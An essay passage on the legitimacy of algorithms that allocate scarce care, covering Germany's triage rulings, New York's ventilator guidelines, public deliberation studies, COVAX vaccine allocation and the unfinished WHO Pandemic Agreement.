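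A woman who has had a serious lung disease since childhood may know, long before any epidemic, that she will be among the 100. Best chances first cuts her chance of survival from 20% to zero so that each of the other 900 can gain 3.9 percentage points. If we tell her that she would have agreed behind the veil, she can answer that she isn't behind it and doesn't agree. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the general objection in the 1970s that a hypothetical contract isn't a contract at all. Her hypothetical agreement may show that the rule is reasonable, but not that she authorised it.

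How much this matters depends on the rule. Most people who are 30 now will one day be 75, so a rule that favours the young would help most of them early in life and disadvantage them later, although each of them faces a particular epidemic at only one age. A rule that puts people with a lifelong condition last disadvantages the same people every time.

More precise software may also make agreement harder. Under a coarse rule, many people don't know where they would rank. If a model could estimate each person's rank from their medical records, and the result were published as it was with the liver calculator, many more people would know before the emergency that they wouldn't get care.

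### Germany asks its parliament

A vote in parliament at least involves real people who know their interests. The disabled people whose complaint led to Germany's 2021 triage ruling had asked for such a vote in 2020, when German doctors were relying on medical societies' recommendations, which had no legal force.

In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations* (2021), the complainants argued that only proceedings in parliament would give the people affected any influence, and that only a statute could guarantee criteria that a court could review. The judges agreed that parliament had to act soon. But they let parliament decide whether to write the criteria into law or to protect disabled people in another way, such as training staff or requiring several people to take each decision.

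The court also limited what parliament could authorise. It said that human dignity forbids weighing one life against another, but that lawmakers may still set criteria for allocating scarce treatment. Doctors may consider a patient's chance of surviving the present illness but not her longer-term survival, because people whose disability shortens their lives, or whose doctors wrongly think it does, would regularly lose out. The court did not object to scoring scales as such, which it thought could make urgent decisions faster and more consistent. But it worried that the frailty scale might rate someone as frail only because she needs help with daily life.

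These limits protect people against prejudice and against a rule that counts years of life, but they don't protect everyone with poor odds. In the veil example, the 100 patients could all be disabled. If 40% is an honest forecast of their chance of surviving this illness, the court's reasoning seems to allow a rule that gives them nothing.

Parliament passed its rule in December 2022, after the worst waves of the pandemic. According to the Library of Congress, doctors could consider only a patient's current and short-term probability of survival, and not disability, age or frailty. Two doctors, each with at least two years' experience in intensive care, generally had to examine the patients independently and agree. Parliament had approved both the criterion and its application by doctors, so a hospital that let software allocate its ventilators would have broken the law even if the software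 had applied the same criterion.

The statute also forbade taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another. Verfassungsblog's *Für eine Neuregelung der pandemiebedingten Triage* (2024), a call for new legislation, argues that this ban made the other triage rules practically irrelevant. Once every ventilator is in use, a new patient with an excellent chance of survival can't displace anyone, and doctors choose only when a ventilator becomes free while several people are waiting. At the height of a surge, a rule about survival would have worked a lot like first come, first served. Members of parliament may well have wanted to protect patients already on a ventilator, but a voter who read only the sentence about survival would have misunderstood what she was supporting.

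In 2025 the court struck the statute down for restricting doctors' occupational freedom, with two of the eight judges disagreeing. The court never ruled on whether the criteria themselves were acceptable, because the power to make such a rule belongs to the 16 states rather than the federal parliament. The law now counts as never having been in force.

Doctors and disability groups disagreed about who had won. The medical chamber in Bremen (Ärztekammer Bremen) welcomed the ruling in *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (2025). Two emergency and intensive care doctors from Bremerhaven had been among those who sued. *Besser spät als nie* (2025), an editorial in the medical journal Hessisches Ärzteblatt, goes further and argues that no statute can regulate triage, because each case needs its own medical and ethical judgement. If that is right, a fixed algorithm cannot regulate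 triage either.

The Deutscher Behindertenrat, Germany's disability council, called the Federal Constitutional Court's ruling on triage rules a fatal signal in *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts zu Triage-Regelungen ist ein fatales Signal* (2025). It feared that protection would now depend on where a patient lives. In a separate paper, the council argued that a doctor's occupational freedom must give way when it conflicts with the right to life or protection from discrimination.

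The council has the better argument about authority. Doctors know more than members of parliament about who is likely to survive, but they have no special standing to decide whether survival should be the only criterion. Their own organisations told the court in 2021 that ad hoc decisions under uncertain rules could put disabled people at risk.

The duty to protect disabled people survived the 2025 ruling, so the states have to act. Deutschlandfunk's *Überleben eines Menschen darf nicht vom Wohnort abhängen* (2025) reports that government disability commissioners asked for uniform rules at once and for disabled people to help write them. In December, Wahlen, a member of Berlin's parliament, asked the city's government what it planned (*Triage-Regelungen des Infektionsschutzgesetzes für verfassungswidrig erklärt*, 2025). The government replied that it wanted the same rules in all 16 states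 and the active participation of groups at risk of discrimination, but gave no timetable. The conference of the states' health ministers (GMK) had a uniform approach to triage on its agenda in 2026.

More than five years after the complaint, Germany again had no statute on pandemic triage. Any state that wants software to do more than advise will probably need a law that says so. If telling doctors which criterion to use restricts their freedom to practise, telling them to accept a program's answer restricts it further.

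### Agreeing on a procedure instead

People who can't agree on a rule may still agree on a fair way to choose one. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed this idea in the late 1990s, after studying how American health insurers decided which treatments to cover. Their standard, called accountability for reasonableness, has four conditions, all of which can apply to an algorithm.

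| Condition | What Daniels and Sabin ask for | What triage software would need |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Public decisions, with the reasons for them | A published goal, time horizon and test results, and the effect of each main fact on a patient's rank |
| Relevance | Reasons that fair-minded people accept as relevant to sharing limited care | A defence of each factor, addressed to the people it harms |
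| Revision and appeals | A way to challenge decisions, and to change them when new evidence or arguments appear | Quick correction of facts, and a slower route for changing the rule |
| Enforcement | Someone who makes sure the other three conditions hold | A regulator with access to the logs and the power to stop the system |

The British liver score would have failed the relevance condition because its five-year horizon was based on the length of a dataset, which a young patient could fairly say has nothing to do with who should get a liver. The scheme also did poorly on the revision condition, as the patient group that had warned about the horizon found.

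Relevance is harder to test in a learned model, which may combine hundreds of facts in ways that nobody chose. Developers can't defend reasons they don't know about, but they could change one fact at a time across thousands of past cases, list the facts that move patients up or down most, and ask a panel whether using each one is acceptable. If a panel had seen that Ruth's software lowered a patient's estimate for arriving by transfer, it would have asked the makers why.

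Her hospital's program also retrained itself every night. Even if the public had approved it in January, a different model would have been choosing patients by March, though no one had decided to change it. To keep approval meaningful, a government could freeze the model, or it could allow small updates and require fresh approval once an update changes the outcome for more than an agreed share of test patients. The second option is probably better, because a new treatment can make a frozen model's forecasts wrong.

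New York's ventilator rules show that even a serious effort can fall far short. The state's Task Force on Life and the Law, a volunteer group of experts and religious leaders, released a draft in 2007 and a final version in 2015. Over more than nine years, 69 members of the Task Force and its clinical group worked on the guidelines. According to Mills, the Task Force organised 13 focus groups in four parts of the state, and these groups included older people, parents, rural residents, minorities and people with serious illnesses. The draft had excluded dialysis patients and people with metastatic cancer from ventilators, but the final version did not.

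But few New Yorkers other than health professionals sent in comments, and disabled people contributed very little. Mills thinks that may have been as much because disability activists had other priorities at the time as because outreach was poor. Adrienne Asch, a blind bioethicist on the Task Force whose dissent appears in a footnote, wanted a lottery "for its objectivity", even if it saved fewer lives.

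The health department later destroyed its records of the 2007 draft. Some survive only because a journalist, Sheri Fink, had requested copies in 2009. Tia Powell, who directed the Task Force when it wrote the draft, told Mills that members needed privacy to speak freely and find common ground. That is a good reason to withhold who said what, but it doesn't justify losing the arguments, which a committee could publish without names, along with any dissent.

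New York also never activated the guidelines, so patients didn't benefit from whatever authority nine years of consultation had given the rules. In 2020 Governor Andrew Cuomo said the state had no protocol for allocating ventilators. Some hospitals tried to follow the guidelines anyway, and others made up their own rules. At NYU Langone, a large hospital system, the head of emergency medicine told doctors that they had "sole discretion" over whom to put on a ventilator, though the hospital later said it had avoided rationing.

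Even a process that met all four conditions would leave some people unconvinced. Asch had a relevant reason and her colleagues presumably heard it, but she still lost. A fair procedure gives someone in her position a reason to respect the decision while still opposing it. This is less than consent, but it may be the most a divided society can expect.

### What people say when someone asks

Researchers in Maryland held 15 half-day forums between 2012 and 2014 to ask how the state should allocate ventilators in a flu pandemic. The 324 participants, who were members of the public or worked in health care and disaster response, discussed six possible principles in small groups. They favoured saving people who were likely to survive in both the short and long term, but didn't want survival to be the only consideration. They differed most from expert guidance on withdrawing a ventilator from one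 patient to give it to another, which many found harder to accept than refusing to start ventilation.

People in Maryland were willing to count long-term survival, which Germany's court forbids. They may have been thinking of patients who would die within months anyway, while the judges were thinking of disabled people who might live for decades. Or the two countries may differ on whether long-term survival should count. Either way, an algorithm with public approval in one place could be unlawful in another.

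The Maryland forums discussed the rule for allocating care, while a British study, *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021), asked members of the public about AI systems that make decisions. It used two citizens' juries, each with 18 people who met for five days. The jurors compared three AI systems, of which the least accurate fully explained its decisions and the most accurate gave no explanation. According to the Jefferson Center, the jurors first learned how AI works and what the law requires, then heard two experts argue for opposite priorities. On the third and fourth days they worked through scenarios about health care, criminal justice and recruitment, with videos of people who worked in those fields.

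The jurors favoured accuracy over explanation for diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients. They valued explanation at least as much as accuracy for recruitment and criminal justice. They reasoned that a wrong medical decision can do grave harm, whereas a rejected job applicant can use an explanation to do better next time. Their preference in the medical cases supports choosing the unexplained machine that saves ten more lives per hundred, and the kidney scenario was also about allocation. But all three options were AI systems, so the jurors weren't choosing between a machine and a doctor.

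People comparing human and machine decision-makers have tended to prefer the human. In 2018, the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray published nine studies in which participants judged moral decisions by people and machines in driving, law, medicine and war. Participants disliked machines making such decisions, even when the results were good, partly because they thought machines couldn't fully think or feel. They objected less to a machine that only advised. Making the machine seem more expert also reduced the aversion somewhat, but it was hard to remove completely.

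These results are eight years old, and participants were reacting to short descriptions of machines that few of them had used. Millions of people have since asked a chatbot about their symptoms. Familiarity doesn't seem to have made the public relaxed about AI in general. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults said its growing use in daily life made them more concerned than excited. But that figure reflects general concern and is a poor guide to opinion on triage, because someone who is worried about AI might still prefer it to an exhausted doctor with no rules to follow.

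A ministry could easily read too much into this evidence by combining answers to different questions. Suppose one survey finds that 70% of people accept a most-lives rule, and another finds that 60% accept software making triage decisions. The share who accept software applying that rule could be anywhere from 30% to 60%, depending on how much the two groups overlap. At 30%, most people would not accept the policy, even though a majority accepts each part of it.

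People can reasonably accept a rule for allocating care without accepting software that applies it, or the reverse. A disabled patient might trust software to run a lottery but not to estimate her chances of survival. A doctor might support saving the most lives but want a colleague to apply that rule. A survey could separate these views by describing the same rule to everyone and telling some participants that a doctor applies it, others that software advises a doctor, and others that software decides. It should also give realistic error rates for all three, because participants might otherwise imagine a perfect doctor or machine, which no hospital could offer.

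### Outvoted, misinformed and unable to leave

Voting gives weak protection to people who know they will lose, because a majority can vote to be treated first even when that does not save the most lives. In the veil example, the 900 gain from best chances first and the 100 lose, so a self-interested vote would pass the rule by nine to one. In that case the rule also saves the most lives. If the small group instead had the better odds, 80% compared with 60% for everyone else, best chances first would save 320 people. But if the 900 voted to put themselves first, only 300 would survive, and the small group would again get nothing.

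Constitutional rights are the usual protection, and the German complaint shows that a small group can use them to overcome parliamentary inaction. A seat on the committee also helps, but random selection doesn't guarantee one. A randomly chosen jury of 18 has a 15% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 10% of the population, and an 83% chance if the group makes up 1%. Organisers therefore need to reserve places for people who would rank low under the proposed rules. Those members will still usually be outvoted, so their reasons should appear in the main text of the record.

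Even a majority can approve a rule without knowing its effects. If asked whether livers should go to the patients who would gain most from them, people would probably say yes without knowing that the British scheme's five-year horizon favours older patients. Before they approve a formula, people need to see it applied to pairs of patients, including some like themselves. A five-day jury has time for this, unlike a ten-minute survey. But 36 unelected jurors can't consent for a country, so their conclusions are best used as evidence for the legislators who will have to vote.

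Deliberation may also end without an answer, as it did in Oregon's advisory committee. A software supplier would have been willing to provide a rule, and a health authority under pressure might have been tempted to accept it. But if the people consulted can't agree, buying software with a rule built in doesn't resolve their disagreement.

Timing is also a problem, because a government has to get approval before an emergency, when few people care. Mills cites research by Ari Ne'eman and colleagues, who found that disability activists had largely ignored crisis standards until Covid-19. Only 26 American states had published ventilator guidelines by then. Once the pandemic drew attention to the rules, activists, lawyers and bioethicists objected, and the plans states later updated came closer to what disability groups wanted.

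It makes sense to write the rule before a new disease appears, when most of us don't know whether the disease will be worse for the young or the old, or whether our own city will run short. By the second month we do know, and we would vote in our own interest. It also makes sense to let people challenge the rule once they see what it does, and to have it expire at fixed intervals, perhaps every few weeks during a crisis, unless legislators renew it. But constant revision would also be unfair, because patients a week apart would face different rules.

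Patients can't opt out of a triage algorithm as they can leave a medical trial, because those who object still need the same ventilators as everybody else. John Locke thought that people tacitly consent to a government by living under it and using its roads. David Hume replied that this was like saying a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority because he doesn't jump into the sea. A patient in intensive care during a pandemic is much like Hume's passenger. At most, a health system can offer her a say in the rule beforehand and a chance to correct the facts about her case now.

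### What a vote can settle

Authorisation matters most when reasonable aims conflict and data can't settle the choice between them. Examples include whether to prevent the next death on the liver list or gain the most years of life, and whether to choose 350 survivors or a rule that leaves nobody without hope. A hospital can tell a family why it followed one rule rather than another if a legislature with the power to decide chose that rule in public, after hearing the people who would lose by it. A software company that chose the same rule in private couldn't give the family that reason.

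Public approval doesn't make a forecast accurate. Even if large majorities in Ruth's region had approved the most-lives rule and the software in separate referendums, the transfer penalty would still have been wrong. Voters would have approved a system that put patients with the better chance first, but the software did the opposite. A majority also can't make it acceptable to rank disabled people last because they are disabled.

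People could still authorise a machine they know to be imperfect, as they do when a government approves a vaccine that will harm a few recipients. To do so, they would need to know roughly how often the machine makes mistakes, which groups those mistakes affect, who can stop it, and what would happen without it.

In New York in 2020, hospitals improvised these decisions without public consent. The lack of consent is therefore as much an objection to a doctor's private rule as to a machine's. Software, however, can apply the same unauthorised choice in every hospital that installs it, whereas a doctor who improvises affects one hospital.

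## Who could authorise an algorithm to allocate between countries?

No legislature can tell countries how to share a scarce vaccine, whereas a German state can pass a triage law and a court can strike it down. COVAX, a scheme for buying and sharing Covid-19 vaccines, is the closest the world has come to agreeing on a formula. WHO ran it with Gavi, which funds vaccines for poorer countries, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which pays for vaccine development.

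COVAX planned to pool aid money with payments from richer countries, invest in several promising vaccines and use its buying power to bargain over prices, according to the medical charity MSF (2021). Very few states stayed out at the start, but R-bloggers' *COVAX Part 1* lists the United States and Russia among them.

### How COVAX divided the doses

WHO (2020) set out the rules in September 2020, before any vaccine was ready. In the first phase, every participating country would receive doses in proportion to its population. The first deliveries would cover 3% of each country's people, roughly enough for health and social care workers, and more would follow until each country reached 20%. In the second phase, if vaccine was still very scarce, countries at greater risk would get their doses faster.

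WHO planned to measure risk in two parts. "Threat" depended mainly on how fast the virus was spreading, and "vulnerability" depended on how weak a country's health services were and how full its hospitals were. WHO's *Allocation Mechanism for COVAX Facility Vaccines* (2020), an explainer for governments, says a weighted average of these measures would determine how fast a country received its doses, but not how many it received. A low-risk country would wait weeks longer.

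WHO hadn't settled the weights, so the ones in this example are hypothetical. Three countries share enough vaccine for 3 million people in each round. In the second phase, country A is entitled to vaccine at twice the normal pace because of its risk score.

| Country | Population | People covered in a first-phase round | People covered in a second-phase round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 million | 300,000 (3%) | 545,000 (5.5%) |
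| B | 40 million | 1,200,000 (3%) | 1,091,000 (2.7%) |
| C | 50 million | 1,500,000 (3%) | 1,364,000 (2.7%) |

Population was an odd basis for the first phase. An ethics annex to the same WHO document ranked ending the pandemic first and protecting the people at greatest risk second, and equal shares don't obviously achieve either. WHO's reasons were partly political, since a fixed share let governments know in advance what they would get, which would encourage them to join.

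Dividing vaccine equally between countries can save fewer lives than giving it to the people most at risk. Suppose two countries have 10 million people each, with 2 million over 65 in one and 300,000 in the other. Suppose also that preventing one death takes 100 vaccinations among people over 65, or 2,000 among younger people. If there is enough vaccine for 2 million people, and each country gets half and vaccinates its oldest people first, they prevent 13,350 deaths. Giving all of it to people over 65 would prevent 20,000, but the older country would get at least 85% of the supply. Older countries also tend to be richer, and many had bought their own vaccine. A formula designed only to save the most lives could therefore have sent COVAX's doses to the countries that least needed its help, unless it also counted the vaccine they already had.

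For each allocation round, the Joint Allocation Taskforce, made up of Gavi and WHO staff, collected information on supply and each country's readiness, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *COVAX* (2021). It ran the allocation model and turned the result into a proposal. A group of 12 independent experts then checked that the proposal was technically sound and free of conflicts of interest, and passed it on to the agencies that bought and shipped the vaccine.

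WHO called the tool an algorithm in the title of its *Allocation logic and algorithm to support allocation of vaccines* (2021). It was closer to a fixed formula than to a learned model, since people chose the shares. Because experts validated each round, it also fitted WHO's later guidance that humans should stay in control.

### What COVAX delivered

COVAX's first shipment abroad, 600,000 doses, reached Ghana on 24 February 2021, 11 weeks after Britain began vaccinating. WHO had planned for at least 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, but COVAX delivered about 900 million. By 23 January 2022 it had allocated 1.68 billion doses and distributed 1.03 billion of them. It had distributed close to 2 billion by the time it closed at the end of 2023.

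The algorithm can't explain most of this shortfall, because it had already assigned the 650 million doses that hadn't arrived by January 2022. Rich governments had signed their own contracts with manufacturers, often before COVAX had the money to compete. COVAX also relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, and India halted large vaccine exports in March 2021 as infections surged. Supplies to COVAX didn't resume until November. Donors later gave away surplus doses, many close to expiry, and poorer countries turned down more than 100 million in December 2021 alone.

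WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, also told Korea JoongAng Daily in October 2026 that some wealthy countries got more doses than they needed while poorer ones were left behind (*WHO chief envisions AI-driven future for global health*).

If a better formula had made every COVAX dose 20% more effective at saving lives, the improvement in 2021 would have been equivalent to about 180 million extra doses, whereas meeting the supply target would have added 1.1 billion.

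The formula did have one serious fault, in that it ignored vaccine a country had bought elsewhere. According to the Associated Press, COVAX sent Britain about 530,000 doses in June 2021, more than twice what it sent to all of Africa that month. That October, WHO changed the method so that only countries with low coverage received doses in the round. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, a Canadian official said the calculations included need and coverage, but also a country's ability to use the doses and its preferred vaccine.

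The planned risk weighting seems never to have determined which countries got vaccine first. By January 2022 COVAX had 436 million doses to offer, and countries asked for only about 100 million. The experts, whose decisions from 2021 appear on WHO's *Independent Allocation of Vaccines Group (IAVG)* page, moved to advising and monitoring in the second phase. Poorer countries got more doses per person from COVAX than richer ones, and the difference was larger after adjusting for how many older people each country had.

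### How the mpox scheme differed

In August 2024 WHO declared an international emergency over mpox, a viral disease that was spreading quickly in and around the Democratic Republic of Congo. WHO and its partners, including the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, set up a new allocation mechanism the next month. They skipped the equal-shares phase and allocated by need from the start.

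In November they assigned 899,000 doses to nine African countries. Congo, which had about four-fifths of the continent's confirmed cases that year, got 85%. Dividing the doses among the nine by population would have given Congo about a fifth.

Agreement was easier for mpox because the outbreak was concentrated in a few countries, which a technical committee could compare without a global formula. Donors also supplied the early doses, so nobody had to explain to a paying government why its share was small. In a pandemic that threatens every country at once, governments might insist on equal shares again.

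### The Pandemic Agreement's missing annex

In May 2025, the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body of member states, adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement to prepare for the next pandemic. Under the text in "The World and Japan" Database (2025), participating manufacturers should give WHO rapid access to 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests as they produce them during a pandemic emergency. They would donate at least half of that share and provide the rest at affordable prices. The world made about 11 billion doses of Covid-19 vaccine in 2021, so a 20% share would have been about 2.2 billion, slightly more than COVAX's target.

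The agreement says distribution must follow "public health risk and need", with particular attention to developing countries, but doesn't say how to measure risk or need. WHO would convene a supply and logistics network. The Conference of the Parties, a meeting of the countries that have ratified the agreement, would define the network's structure and functions at its first session. So the Conference would have the most obvious claim to approve a formula, and WHO would probably run it.

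The Conference can't meet yet because the agreement isn't in force. Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026), which reprints a WHO statement, says countries can't sign or ratify it until they finish an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the benefits of studying them. In November 2026, after a ninth round of talks, negotiators reported significant progress but no final text. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) says three more rounds will follow in January, February and March, aimed at finishing before the Assembly meets in May 2027.

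The main dispute is over a bargain in which countries that find a new virus would share samples and its genetic sequence, and in return they want a guaranteed share of the products. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reported in July 2026 that developed countries wanted to let users access sequences anonymously. If WHO doesn't know which companies used a sequence, it can't hold them to a contract, and there may be no doses to allocate by any formula.

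Control of the system is also unsettled. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that at the September 2026 talks, countries were still discussing who should sit on the system's advisory group and to whom it should report. If an algorithm ends up advising that group, these decisions will matter a good deal to the countries that lose out in the allocation.

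Even a finished agreement would leave about 80% of production to national purchasing. Each country "shall consider" setting aside some of its purchases for other countries, and "should avoid" excessive stockpiles. Third World Network's *WHO Pandemic Agreement* concludes that the agreement doesn't do enough to close the gaps in access. That seems right, because a government could comply with both clauses and share very little.

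### What AI would add

COVAX's method needed little more than population figures and a count of doses. AI could forecast where a disease will spread, how much vaccine each country can use and when, and which shipments are likely to expire. It could also recalculate allocations every day, whereas COVAX's experts published decisions more than three weeks apart, on 17 September, 13 October and 5 November 2021.

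The clearest gain would come from sending each country only as many doses as it can use before they expire. Suppose 10 million doses expire in eight weeks. Country D can administer 500,000 a week and country E can administer a million. If each gets 5 million, a million of D's doses will expire unused. If D gets 3 million and E gets 7 million, all the doses can be used.

Governments have tried similar methods within their own borders. In Sierra Leone, researchers from the University of Pennsylvania helped the government use a machine-learning model to divide essential medicines among health facilities. They found that districts using the model consumed about 19% more of those medicines. The result is encouraging because Sierra Leone's records are far from complete. But the facilities all belonged to one health system, and one government could decide to use the model.

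Several African governments have agreed by treaty to let software determine their drought insurance payments. They pay premiums to African Risk Capacity, an agency of the African Union, which uses satellite rainfall data to estimate how many people a drought has harmed and pays governments on that basis. In 2016 Malawi declared an emergency, with about 6.5 million people short of food, but the software estimated that drought had affected only about 20,000 and triggered no payment. The estimate was based on a slow-maturing maize, but many farmers had switched to a faster one. The agency corrected the model and paid $8.1 million, which reached Malawi the following January. Malawi had consented to the scheme about as fully as a state can, but its people still waited for help because the model lacked information that local farmers could have supplied.

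### Thin data and borrowed models

A model that ranks countries by risk would need reliable figures from all of them. WHO left death rates and infections among health workers out of its original risk measures because countries' data were too patchy and inconsistent. It later estimated that the pandemic caused about 14.9 million extra deaths in 2020 and 2021, but countries had reported 5.4 million deaths from Covid-19. A formula based on reported deaths would have favoured the countries that recorded deaths most completely.

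WHO instead chose the effective reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect. Analysts estimate it from the trend in reported cases, so it can be accurate even where laboratories miss most infections, provided they always miss the same share. Suppose infections rise from 1,000 to 1,500 a week, but laboratories detect 40% of them in the first week and, because they are overwhelmed, only 20% in the second. Reported cases would fall from 400 to 300. The software would register a shrinking outbreak and slow the country's deliveries while its hospitals were filling up.

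Past use is a poor guide to need as well. Suppose two countries each need 100,000 doses of a medicine a month, but one receives only 60,000 and uses them all. A model trained on past use would send it 60,000 again. This is the same label bias that Obermeyer's team found in American hospitals. COVAX considered each country's ability to use doses, which carries a similar risk. This prevents waste for now, but a country with too few refrigerators could keep getting fewer doses unless it gets more refrigerators.

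More advanced AI can fill some gaps, for instance by estimating infections from sewage samples or clinic visits. But developers would need good local data to check those estimates, and the country lacks that data.

Most developers also work far from the countries concerned. Speakers at a 2026 discussion series, summarised in Harvard Gazette's *When AI meets global health*, said that a few high-income countries build most of the models, and that poorer countries risk becoming mainly markets and testing grounds for them. Some of these countries are building their own. Alexandre Chiavegatto Filho, a professor in São Paulo who appeared on the podcast Global Health Matters, develops models for Brazil's health system. But Brazil has large hospitals, universities and plenty of data, and many countries that depend on donated vaccine have much less.

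### Jiho Cha's proposal and its critics

Jiho Cha, a doctor and member of South Korea's parliament, wants global health to rely on AI far more widely. He sought to become WHO's next director-general but isn't on the final list of candidates. In *One Doctor, Eight Billion Patients* (2026), he proposes "Universal Intelligence Coverage" for health. He argues that human judgement, the ability to recognise who is ill, decide what to do and act, is the resource health systems have depended on longest, and that they distribute it more unequally than medicine or money.

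This is a strong argument for places where a patient may never see a doctor. It also has some force in allocation, because a ministry with only a few epidemiologists has to accept somebody else's estimate of its needs, while one with a good model of its own could dispute the figures. Cha asks who the technology will work for and who will control it, and doesn't assume that it will serve everyone.

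Critics doubt AI is the best use of the money. Chinasa Okolo, an AI governance researcher quoted by Harvard Gazette, argued that investment in it shouldn't come at the expense of hospitals, supply chains and health workers. COVAX's worst problems were too few doses, late deliveries and short shelf lives, which supports her argument. Forecasts might have reduced waste, but they couldn't have replaced missing exports or kept vaccines cold. Louise Ivers, who directs the Harvard institute that convened the series, worried about a lack of accountability, which is harder to fix when the developer, the funder and the patient are in three different countries.

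### Authority without a world electorate

Governments can consent to a formula through the World Health Assembly. In the committee vote on the Pandemic Agreement, 124 countries supported it, none opposed it and 11 abstained. Each member state has one vote, so countries with less than 5% of the world's people could form a majority. But an agreement of this kind binds only the countries that ratify it, so that majority could not impose a formula on the others.

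Ratification gives a formula more authority than hypothetical consent would. But many governments aren't accountable to their own people, and some people have no government willing to represent them. COVAX planned to reserve 5% of its vaccine, up to 100 million doses by the end of 2021, for refugees, asylum seekers and others whom national programmes might miss. It delivered only a few million. Manufacturers wanted protection from lawsuits, which the aid groups that would have given the injections couldn't offer. No one at the Assembly could vote on behalf of the people the reserve was meant for, and no body there represents patients rather than states.

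An allocator can also get its authority from holding the supply. Since 1997, WHO, UNICEF, MSF and the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies have decided together which countries get emergency vaccines from shared stockpiles, including those for cholera and yellow fever. When cholera vaccine ran short in October 2022, they cut the standard two doses to one so that more people could have some protection. No electorate chose these organisations, but countries accept their decisions, largely because the organisations know the diseases and because a government that rejected a decision would have no better way to get the vaccine quickly.

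That advantage disappears in a pandemic because countries with factories can keep what they make. The United States was absent from the final talks on the agreement after announcing that it would leave WHO, according to Governing Pandemics (2025), and its companies are among the largest vaccine producers. A contract between WHO and a manufacturer would help, but India stopped the Serum Institute's exports in 2021 even though Gavi had a contract with the company. The agreement only calls for emergency trade restrictions to be targeted, proportionate, transparent and temporary. Having factories in more countries would protect the supply better than any clause in a contract or the agreement.

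WHO is also weaker than it was when it designed COVAX. The Jakarta Post's *Electing a new WHO boss* (2026) reports that WHO cut its staff by 25% in a year and that its 2026–27 budget was still $300 million short in May. WHO may therefore have to rely on a technology company to build and run its models, and governments that ratified an agreement with each other would not have agreed to that company's choices.

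Because sharing depends on cooperation, a more accurate formula could save fewer lives than a cruder one. Suppose each dose saves 25% more lives when an AI system allocates vaccine than when countries receive shares by population. If countries that distrust the system hold back a fifth of the supply, the gain disappears. Any health minister can check a population share against census figures. To be trusted as much, a risk model would need published code and weights approved by the Conference of the Parties. Each country would also need to be able to run the model on its own figures and correct them before the doses shipped.
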